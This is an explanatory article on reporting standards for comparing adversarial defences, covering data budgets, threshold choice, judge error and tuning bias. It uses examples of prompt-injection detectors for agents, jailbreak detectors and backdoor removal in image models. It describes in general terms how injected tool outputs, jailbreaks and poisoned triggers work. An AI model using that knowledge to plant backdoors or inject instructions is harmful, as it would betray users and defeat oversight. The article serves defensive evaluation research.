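# Reporting standards for comparing adversarial defences: data budgets and confidence intervals

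## What a comparison of two defences measures

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail. The attacker may alter the system's input, plant instructions in text it reads, or tamper with its training data. A defence is any change to a model or system meant to keep it working correctly under attack. Many defences have been proposed, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the literature on adversarial robustness at more than 3,000 papers.

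A paper that proposes a new defence usually has a table in which the new defence beats older ones. The scores depend on the defences, but also on the attack, who or what decides whether an attack has succeeded, the data used to develop each defence, and which test cases happened to be sampled.

### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training works on the model itself. An image classifier that labels a photograph of a ship correctly may call it a frog after someone shifts each pixel by an amount no viewer would notice. To harden the classifier, its developer trains it on images altered in just this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as one optimisation problem:

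minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss (a measure of error) and S the set of changes open to the attacker. At each training step, a program searches for the change δ that raises the error most on each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, their model still classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they ran. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists results for 98 CIFAR-10 models under this kind of attack, and the best reaches 75.28%.

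A detector screens a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Many detectors guard agents, which are programs in which a language model reads email, checks calendars or calls other tools for a user. An outsider can plant instructions in the text those tools return, which is called prompt injection. The detector scores each tool output, and the system drops any output whose score passes a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. A user wants a bill paid and a password changed. After the agent changes the password, the tool returns "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly released detector, gives that harmless output a score of 1.00, so the system drops it and the task fails even though there was no attack. Other detectors screen users' prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model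 to comply with requests it should refuse.

Backdoor removal repairs a model that was trained on tampered data. The attacker adds training images that carry a small mark, the trigger, and labels them all with one chosen class. The resulting model behaves normally on images without the trigger but assigns images with it to the attacker's class. The defender does not know the trigger. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) gave the defender 5% of the training set as clean examples and used them to retrain the model briefly. Before the repair, a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor from the BadNets attack assigned 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class and classified 93.81% of clean images correctly. After it, the figures were 10.88% and 92.03%. The ranking of two defences can depend on the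 dataset. An older method, FT-SAM, did better on the CIFAR-10 test, with 2.78% and 92.85%, but against the same attack on a set of traffic-sign images, it left the backdoor fully working while the new method cut the attack's success to 6.78%.

### The scores

Most results in these tables are one of four rates. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the evaluators tried. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, so lower is better. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags.

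A measure of protection means little without a measure of how much the defence harms normal performance. A detector that flagged everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. JasperLS, one of the fifteen detectors in Liu's test, comes fairly close. At its default threshold, it flags 78.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and would stop 97.9% of the tasks. Even a moderate flag rate can stop many tasks, since a single task can involve several tool calls. PIGuard flags 29.5% of harmless outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a system that screens exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, measured on a month of production traffic. This rate includes correct refusals, but when nearly all traffic is harmless it should be close to the rate for harmless traffic alone. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.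 Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones trailed by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark.

Setting a detector's threshold to catch more attacks also produces more false alarms, so two detectors are comparable only at the same operating point, usually a stated false-positive rate. Liu uses a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, PIGuard catches 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, while Horizon-Labs, a detector built for agent inputs, catches 82.2%.

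Papers also calculate "attack success rate" differently. For backdoor attacks, *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) counts all inputs whose true class is not the attacker's class, while *DHBE* (2023) counts only those that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Suppose 1,000 images lie outside the attacker's class, and the model classifies 900 of them correctly without the trigger. The trigger sends 50 of the 1,000 to the attacker's class, including 20 that the model had already misclassified. The attack success rate is then 5% (50/1,000) by the first definition and 3.3% (30/900) by the second. A model with a 5% rate may still misclassify some of the other 95%, because a triggered image can land in a class that is neither the attacker's nor the true one. For that reason, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) separately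 reports "poisoned accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that get their true label.

Jailbreak detectors raise a similar problem. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the detector and the model behind it then produces harmful content. A poor detector will therefore show a low attack success rate if the model refuses most harmful requests. *SoK* also reports the share of attacks that pass the detector, which separates the detector's performance from the model's refusals.

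### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right answer for every change the attacker may make. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy, the share of images on which this holds, is generally intractable, and that for common definitions of a small change the problem is NP-hard (no fast general method is known) even for a single-layer network. Evaluators run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test images, and better attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Proof-based methods give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

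A defended model's score can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports scores from 48.10% to 60.44% for the same defended CIFAR-10 model under different attacks. A reader who saw only the higher score would credit the defence with about twelve points that are due to a weaker attack.

Tightening the bound requires an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that off-the-shelf attacks are not enough because they had been tuned against earlier defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack can fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented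 thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests.

The same distinction holds for language models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a prompt from a fixed set never adjusts to how the defence responds. An attacker who reads the response can revise the next attempt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against both kinds of attacker. One uses a fixed pop-up and landing page, and the other refines them separately for each defence. Liu used only the fixed attacks included in public benchmarks and therefore calls the detection rates upper bounds.

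A defence's score is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. This matters more for a comparison than for a single score, because the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the true difference. Suppose defence A scores 52% and defence B scores 56%. If an attack designed for B would lower its accuracy to 45%, and no attack lowers A's below 51%, then A is more robust even though the published scores rank B higher.

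### What "B is better than A" claims

Write A(x) for the score of defence A on test case x: 1 if the defence holds, 0 if the attacker wins. B(x) is the same for defence B. The claim that B is better is a claim that

Δ = E[ B(x) − A(x) ] > 0

where E stands for the average over a whole population of test cases, most of which nobody will ever run. What a paper's table contains is an estimate of Δ, the average difference over the few hundred or few thousand cases in the test set. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, insist on this separation between the quantity and its estimate. Two attack success rates are worth comparing, they argue, only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate measures its quantity properly.

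Δ can be attributed to the defences only if the attack, the judge, the protected model and the training recipe stay fixed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes much the same point about harm rates, which change with the procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling even when the model stays the same.

Adaptive attacks have to differ from defence to defence, so a fair comparison has to hold the attacker's knowledge, access and effort fixed instead. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. The rival got one response per prompt, while the new method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. A prompt that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. This example compares attacks, but it would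 be equally unfair to compare a defence that faced one try per prompt with a defence that faced 392.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and it can be wrong. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share h of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is hα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.6 and 0.46. Values of h = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the first system, and h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second, would produce these rates. Using the same judge for both defences therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if one of them changes the style of the model's answers and the judge is less accurate on that style.

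The training recipe belongs on the list because a method such as adversarial training is a procedure, and running it from different random starting points produces different models. A claim about the procedure therefore needs more evidence than a claim about one released model.

A comparison can go wrong even when the attack and the judge are held fixed. In a hypothetical example, a team tests its new detector, B, against an older one, A, on 200 injected tool outputs and 1,000 harmless ones. A misses 40 injections and B misses 30. The agent obeys every injection that gets through, so the attack success rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the team reports an improvement.

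Perhaps B's training set had 50,000 examples and A's had 5,000. If A also missed 30 after retraining on the larger set, the gain would come from the data rather than B's design.

The difference may come from the thresholds. A's developers fixed theirs in advance, and on this test it flags 4 of the 1,000 harmless outputs. The team chose B's threshold using those same 1,000 outputs, setting it to flag 10, the most that a 1% limit allows. B is therefore running at a more sensitive setting. If A were also set to flag 10, it might catch ten more injections and match B.

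B may also have caught more injections by luck. Suppose the detectors disagree on 50 of the injections, with B alone catching 30 and A alone catching 20. If each detector were equally likely to be the one that caught each of these injections, B would still catch 30 or more of them about one time in ten.

A difference in training data alone can make one defence look much better than another. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, as injection detectors. They changed only the probe's training examples. In applications that the training data covered, the probe's false-positive rate on attack-free copies of attacked conversations fell from a median of 59% to 17%. For harmless text formatted like an injection, it fell from 95% to 11%. Someone who presented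 the second probe as a new design, without mentioning the data, could have claimed a large improvement.

Liu also chose the 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs as the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Because every detector had this advantage, it distorts the ranking much less than it would have if only one had.

### Other things called a budget

A defence's data budget is the amounts, kinds and sources of all the data that influenced it before its final test. The literature also uses "budget" for several other things, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

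A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an input. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A query budget limits how often the attacker may try the defended system; *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* sets it at 10 rounds. A compute budget limits the processing used to train or test a defence. Croce and colleagues are concerned with testing when they aim for accurate evaluation with a reasonable amount of computation. Kaur adds a testing budget, which for a benchmark is the number of prompts an evaluator has the resources to run.

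The perturbation and query budgets describe the attacker, not the defender. Papers on image classifiers in particular tend to state the perturbation budget exactly, but every model in a table can face the same limit of 8/255 while one was trained on ten times as much data as another.

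## What belongs in a defence's data budget

Data belong in a defence's budget if the defence would have come out differently without them. "The defence" means the finished product, including its weights, thresholds and design. Images used to retrain the model count, because other images would have produced other weights. So do images used only to pick a threshold, and attacks that a researcher studied before designing the method.

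A defence's data budget should include all the data it used, even data it could have done without. *GARD* (2026) describes a way to remove backdoors from models that match images with text. It uses 20,000 ImageNet images, 20 of them from the class the attacker chose. Without those 20, the attack success rate after repair fell from 0.82% to 0.03%, and clean accuracy from 61.01% to 60.02%. The method evidently doesn't need them, but they helped produce the first repaired model, so they belong in that model's data budget.

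Read literally, the test misses data that could have changed the defence but did not. For example, a team might try its default threshold on 500 validation images, like the result and keep the threshold. The threshold would have been the same without the images, but a bad result would have led the team to change it, so the choice depended on them. A safer test is whether the defence could have been different without these data, or with different data in their place.

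The test can also count too much, since nearly everyone who designs a backdoor defence has read about BadNets, and results on CIFAR-10 have shaped the whole field. A workable limit is to count data that the developers, their programs or any model they borrowed processed, but not general knowledge of the literature. Data that every defence in a table used in the same way need only one mention, because they can't explain a difference between the defences.

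### What the literature records

The test suits backdoor removal well, because researchers normally give the defender a small set of clean examples. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. For each paper, they recorded whether the defender has clean data, poisoned data, the model's weights or its internal features, and whether the method needs extra models or labelled or unlabelled data beyond the training set.

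Abad and colleagues found that defences commonly require extra models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Among defences that act before training begins, poisoned examples are the second most used resource. Many methods also assume access to clean training data. Abad and colleagues call this unrealistic for people who download models from a public repository such as Hugging Face, because they might collect similar data but would rarely have the original examples.

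These codes show what kind of help a defender gets, but not how much. A defence with 100 clean images and one with 10,000 would both get a "yes". The amounts can differ widely even within one comparison. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares its method with ten others, two of which, fine-pruning and NAD, receive 5% clean samples. Three others start from trusted "seed" examples equal to 0.2%, 1% and 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that would be 100, 500 and 5,000 images.

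### Pretraining and training data

Pretraining data are the data used to train any ready-made model that a defence uses. A paper should give the model's name and version, along with the pretraining dataset's name, size and type of labels, such as captions or class names. It should also state whether that dataset might contain the test images.

Training data are the examples used to fit the defence's own weights. In backdoor work, they can include the suspect training set itself. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods with several kinds of access. ABL, DBD and ASD train a model from the suspect data, others such as PIPD use both the suspect data and the backdoored model, and fine-pruning needs the backdoored model and a clean subset. A table that mixes these methods should state which of them used the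 suspect data, how many examples each processed and whether it relied on the labels. DBD, for instance, first learns from the images alone, so false labels can't affect it at that stage. A reader also needs to know whether the training examples came from the same dataset as the test set, and whether any example appears in both.

### Verified clean examples

Backdoor removal methods are usually given 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept that amount fixed and changed where the images came from. They held back 5% of CIFAR-10 before training the backdoored models, and prepared separate sets of the same size from brightness-shifted images, generated images and shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets.

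| Source of the clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from CIFAR-10 | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| Brightness-shifted | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| Generated | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| ImageNet | 76.42% | 1.67% |

All four sets removed the backdoor, but the ImageNet set lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than the held-back images did. Two papers could both report "5% clean data" and differ by that much in accuracy only because their clean data came from different sources.

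Wei and colleagues also tested clean images that the backdoored model had already seen in training. These preserved accuracy best but sometimes left in place a backdoor that unseen images would have helped to remove. The researchers built this set using their own records of which images they had poisoned. A real defender has no such records and would have to filter the data, with some risk of error.

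A report on a clean set should give the number of examples, the number per class, their source and whether the model had already trained on them. It should also say who verified the examples and how. Some studies take the clean set from the benchmark's test split, and they must then exclude those images from the final test.

### What a clean set does to a model with no backdoor

Papers on backdoor removal usually report how much clean accuracy the model lost, and readers attribute this loss to removing the backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) checked this with a control. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison, then applied the same defence to both. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses comes from running the defence. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. Most twins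 had ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench, the benchmark software they used, cannot run without any. They accepted a twin only if the attack worked on less than 5% of triggered images, and separate tests with no poisoned images gave similar results.

On BadNets, seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points on average, and the eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33.2. SAU lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on the poisoned models and 2.70 on the twins, so the drop on the poisoned models can hardly be due to removing a backdoor. Abad and colleagues had also recommended reporting a defence's effect when there is no backdoor, and found that most papers don't discuss it. In their tests on CIFAR-100 models with no poison, average accuracy after the defence ranged from 3.6% for AIBD to 82.4% for BadExpert.

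The size of the clean set changes how much accuracy a defence loses. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to clean images, then retrains what is left. Xu, Xu and Zhu ran it on ten CIFAR-10 models with no backdoor, removing 30% of the channels in the larger layers each time. With 1% of the clean data, it lowered accuracy by 3.79 points (95% confidence interval 3.25 to 4.33). With 5% the drop was 2.17 points (1.82 to 2.51), and with all of the data it was 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47). Four well-known defence papers that they audited report drops of 0.2 to 3.6 points for their own methods. Changing only the size of the clean set can move fine-pruning across almost that whole range, even when there is no backdoor to remove.

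The accuracy loss may shrink with more clean data because of the extra training steps rather than the extra images. The retraining always made ten passes through the clean set, which means 5,000 image presentations with 1% of the data and 500,000 with all of it. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, therefore took about a hundred times as many steps with the full set. Xu, Xu and Zhu attribute the trend to the steps. They point to plain fine-tuning, where the accuracy loss rose from 0.28 points with 1% of the data to 1.06 with 10%, then fell to −0.08 (a slight gain) with all of it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by holding the number of steps fixed while adding images. Until someone does, a paper that states the size of its clean set should also state the number of training steps.

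A small downside can also mean that the defence did very little. Fine-tuning with 1% of the data had a small downside, but it removed the backdoor from the poisoned versions of these models in none of ten runs, compared with all ten when it used all of the data.

The *TARE* study also explains some reported gains in accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its models for 100 passes and ordinarily reduces the size of the training steps towards the end so that the model settles. For three attacks, including WaNet, which warps images slightly, the first reduction comes too late to take effect. This leaves the models under-trained, and a defence that retrains them on clean data completes their training. Three such defences raised the accuracy of never-poisoned twins trained this way by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the twins were trained with the ordinary schedule. Xu, Yang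 and colleagues had reported a 3.4% improvement from their own method on WaNet. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran that method on never-poisoned twins, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 0.41 points with the ordinary one.

### Known attack examples

Examples of the attack are much more informative than clean examples, because they contain the pattern the defence has to detect. They might be poisoned training images or images with the trigger for a backdoor defence, or earlier injections for a prompt-injection detector. A paper should state how many attack examples the defence used, which attacks they came from, how they were identified as attacks, and whether the same attacks appear in the test. Having no image in common is weak evidence that the test attack was new to the defence, because images of different animals can carry an identical trigger.

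### Validation and calibration data

Developers use validation data to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They use calibration data to set a detector's threshold, usually to reach a stated false-positive rate. Neither kind necessarily changes the model's weights, and both are easy to leave out of a description of the defence.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a score and prunes those below a threshold. BackdoorBench's version tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest attack success on the test set, provided that clean accuracy stays within a set limit. Measuring attack success requires test images carrying the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. On CIFAR-10, there are 9,000 of these, made from the test images outside the attacker's target class. They belong in ANP's data budget even though ANP never trains on them.

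Xu, Xu and Zhu used the saved results to choose pruning thresholds again, with a rule that ignores attack success and prunes as much as the accuracy limit allows. This rule still removed the backdoor in all eleven BadNets runs, but the accuracy loss on never-poisoned twins rose from 2.49 points (0.39 to 4.60) to 6.44 (5.11 to 7.77). Across all attacks, the two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned models, but in only 35 of 110 on twins. Because the twins had no backdoor to find, the original rule was following random variation in attack success and often pruned very little, which made ANP's accuracy loss look small.

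For validation data, a paper should report how many examples there were, what labels they had and which choices they were used to make. If the developers tried twenty settings on the test set, the test set is also validation data. For calibration data, the paper should report how many harmless examples there were, which application they came from and whether any also appear in the test set. The number matters because, with 100 harmless examples and a 1% limit on false positives, a single unusual example can determine the threshold. The paper should also state whether each baseline received the same tuning effort.

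### Cases the developers read

Someone who reads fifty injections that a detector missed and then rewrites its rules has used those fifty cases as data, even if no model was trained on them. Papers rarely have a place to record this.

CGD, a defence by Xu, Yang and colleagues, is a fairly visible example. They plot a model's loss on triggered images during training for LC, SIG and CTRL, three attacks that leave the labels correct. The loss is unusually low early in training, and one of CGD's two rules for spotting poisoned images relies on this. The same three attacks are the only correct-label attacks in the main evaluation. If the team saw those curves before settling on the rule, good results on these attacks don't show that the rule works on unfamiliar ones. The team also tried five attack variants meant to evade CGD, and attack success after the defence was at most 2.4%. This is better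 evidence, though some of the variants were modified versions of SIG.

A paper can list the attacks and datasets that its developers examined, give a rough number of cases and mark those that reappear in the test. Developers can also avoid this overlap. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) chose two important settings of their poison detector using clean CIFAR-100 test images, before looking at any poisoned data. They then ran their final tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 test images count towards the data budget, but they contain no information about the attacks.

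### A few verified examples or many class labels

SAGE cleans a training set before training. Its default verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and SAGE compares every remaining training image with the 22. It removes an image if the weighted vote of the most similar examples gives a poison probability of at least 50%. Against three attacks that plant 500 poisoned images, it found at least 480 on average and kept attack success to 5% or less.

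Earlier methods that use a verified clean set assume between 100 and 10,000 images. Deep k-NN, another alternative to SAGE, needs no verified images but relies on the class labels of all 50,000 training images. SAGE has by far the smallest budget by a simple count of images.

Deciding whether someone has tampered with a picture is much harder than seeing that it shows a frog. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures. If a class label takes five seconds and a careful forensic check takes ten minutes, then verifying 100 examples takes longer (about 17 hours) than labelling 10,000 (about 14 hours).

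Even a budget of 22 examples may understate the work of finding the poisoned images. One image in a hundred is poisoned in these tests, so an inspector who picked images at random and never made a mistake would check about 200, on average, to find two poisoned ones. An inspector who missed 86% of the poisoned images would have to check about 1,400. A defender who is already investigating an incident might find two much sooner. Because the number of examples inspected can vary this much, a paper should report it as well as the number the defence kept.

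How the examples are spread across classes also matters. SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random, compared with 180 to 220 when they took an equal number from each class. With random draws, it also needed about five known poisons, instead of two, to find most of the other poisons.

SAGE's data budget includes the 22 images and the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-100 training images that its comparison network learned from. SAGE would not exist without the CIFAR-100 images, so they pass the test. Anyone can download them, but how easy they are to obtain doesn't determine how much they influence the defence.

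### A defence with no data of its own

CGD needs no verified clean images. It uses CLIP, a public model that was trained on captioned images and can sort pictures into classes it never trained on. If an image's label is implausible given CLIP's predictions, CGD flags the image as possibly poisoned. It then retrains the suspect model, using CLIP's predictions as a guide. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate across eleven attacks to 0.2%.

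The version of CLIP in these experiments was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. Xu, Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that those images belong in the defence's data budget. When they removed CLIP's guidance from the retraining step but still used CLIP to help sort the images, average attack success was 53.5%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classifies only 13.4% of images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On that dataset, BPP, one of the three attacks they tried, still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence.

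CGD held up when the team deliberately added noise to CLIP's predictions. With CLIP's accuracy down to 11.6% on CIFAR-100, attack success stayed at or below 5%. However, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so 11.6% is more than ten times the accuracy of guessing. The degraded predictions still carried a good deal of information, so the result does not show that CLIP's training hardly matters.

A data budget should distinguish between an encoder (the part of a model that turns an input into numbers) that a defence borrows and one that it protects. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) presents a detector that uses only the incoming image and the suspect encoder. Every defence of that encoder starts from the same pretraining data, so a comparison needs to list those data only once. CGD borrows CLIP, which its rivals do not have, so a comparison with them should list CLIP's pretraining data separately under CGD.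 Any data used to choose the BackdoorIDS detector's settings would also count, even though the detector needs no such data when it runs.

### Can one number sum up the budget?

The table lists the main entries for four defences on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning and ANP are listed with the 5% clean set that BackdoorBench gives them.

| Defence | Data behind borrowed or separately trained models | Suspect training images processed | Images verified as clean | Known attack images |
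|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | none | none | 2,500 | none |
| ANP in BackdoorBench | none | none | 2,500 | 9,000 triggered test images |
| SAGE | 50,000 labelled images | 50,000 | 20 | 2 |
| CGD | about 2 billion captioned images | 50,000 | none | none |

Adding up each row would make CGD's budget tens of thousands of times larger than SAGE's, almost entirely because of captions that nobody wrote for this purpose. Counting only verified images would give CGD a budget of zero. Hours of expert work would be a more sensible unit, but would leave out free data, which can be just as influential.

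Converting the entries to a common unit at fixed rates would not help, because defences gain different amounts from the same data. Xu, Yang and colleagues took several older defences that normally receive 5% verified clean data and gave them the roughly 70% of the training set that CLIP had sorted as clean. Average success across two simple attacks fell from 51.1% to 1.4% against MCR but rose from 16.5% to 25.7% against I-BAU.

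A comparison can be fair without a total. If the winning defence used no more data than its rival under any entry, and the data were of the same kind and source, extra data can't explain its lead. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes close to this. On VOC, a set of everyday photographs, its method left a median attack success rate of 16.3% with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and 26.9% with 1.25%. The best rival left 94.5% with 5%. On MTSD, a set of traffic-sign images, the method left 10.8% with the smaller budget, against 65.3% for the best rival with the larger one.

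Such a result is not quite conclusive, because more data do not always help and a rival might conceivably do better with less. Running both defences at several budgets would show whether it does. The same approach is the natural remedy when each defence has more of one kind of data than the other, as SAGE and fine-pruning do, provided that both methods can use the data. Fine-pruning, for example, has no obvious use for two known poisons. When a method cannot use the other's data, the comparison is between two combinations of method and data, and the results can show which combination did better but not how much of the difference is due to the method.

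## Tuning, thresholds and equal effort for baselines

One team can get more out of the same data than another by trying more settings. These include the learning rate (the size of each training step), when training stops and a detector's threshold. If a team picks a setting by its results on certain cases, it has used those cases as tuning data. BackdoorBench does this with ANP's pruning threshold.

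### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose a team tries k configurations of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and tests each on n cases. A measured score typically misses the truth by about one standard error:

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 1,000 cases, the standard error σ is 1.6 percentage points. Some configurations score above 50% by luck, and the team reports the highest score. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of k scores averages 50% plus c × σ, where c is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The table gives the resulting inflation in percentage points.

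| Configurations tried | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

With twenty configurations and 1,000 cases, the team would report 53% on average. An equally good baseline that it ran once, at the published settings, would average 50%.

The real inflation is usually smaller, because configurations tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

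A separate validation set removes the bias. The team picks the best configuration on the validation cases and then runs it once on the test cases. The luck that helped it on the validation cases doesn't carry over to the test cases, so its test score averages 50%, however many configurations the team tried. The bias returns if the team looks at the test score and then tries more settings.

A validation set does not make the tuning effort equal, though. When configurations differ in true performance, a team that tries twenty will usually find a better one than a team that tries one. The gain in test score is real, but it comes from the search, and an equal search might have improved the baseline as much.

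A random seed is a setting too. MTK is a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's path through a language model's layers with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmless, and its seed determines which examples it stores. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reran MTK with 50 seeds on each of four language models. The seeds in the released code ranked first on three models and second on the fourth for how well MTK separated attacks from harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose these seeds, but seeds chosen without seeing the results would very rarely rank so high on all four models. The seed also determines which attack prompts go into the test, so a seed may rank high partly because its test is easier.

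### When to stop adversarial training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on new images when they train for longer, which ordinary classifiers rarely do. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues reached 56.8% robust accuracy shortly after the first scheduled learning-rate cut. Its robust accuracy fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the model was still improving on its training images.

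TRADES, a well-known 2019 successor to plain adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, eight points above a fully trained model from the older method. But the TRADES figure came from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%, less than a point above the older method (measured with a slightly different version of the attack). When they stopped the older method early as well, using the same architecture and attack as TRADES, it reached 57.7%, above the published TRADES result. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains over plain adversarial training.

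The checkpoints for both methods had been chosen using the test set. To find out how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images and stopped training a smaller network when its robust accuracy on those images was best. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, 0.2 points below the 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

The bias was small because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which puts the standard error at about half a percentage point, and because neighbouring checkpoints misclassify mostly the same images. The differences between early and late checkpoints were also much larger than the noise, so choosing with almost any reasonable sample of images would have given a good checkpoint. Most of the benefit of early stopping was therefore real, but the comparison was unfair because only one method used it.

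Rice and colleagues also tried established remedies for overfitting. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, reached 51.2% at the end of training, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, reached 50.9%. Both scored lower than plain training stopped at a point chosen using the 1,000 held-back images. Comparing either remedy only with a fully trained baseline would not have shown this.

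### Is tuning on the test set harmful?

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the damage this practice does, though for ordinary accuracy and not for defences. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings. They picked one model by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

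On CIFAR-10, picking by test accuracy raised the average score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On RTE, a language task with far fewer examples, it added 1.26 to 2.81 points. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set changed rankings far more often when only one model was tuned that way. When they tuned every model on the test set, only 2 of 40 changed rank, and in both cases the models that swapped places were nearly tied. But 18 of 40 overtook a rival when they were tuned on the test set and their rivals on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues do not endorse test-set tuning, but they argue that a comparison can still be meaningful if everyone has done it and says so.

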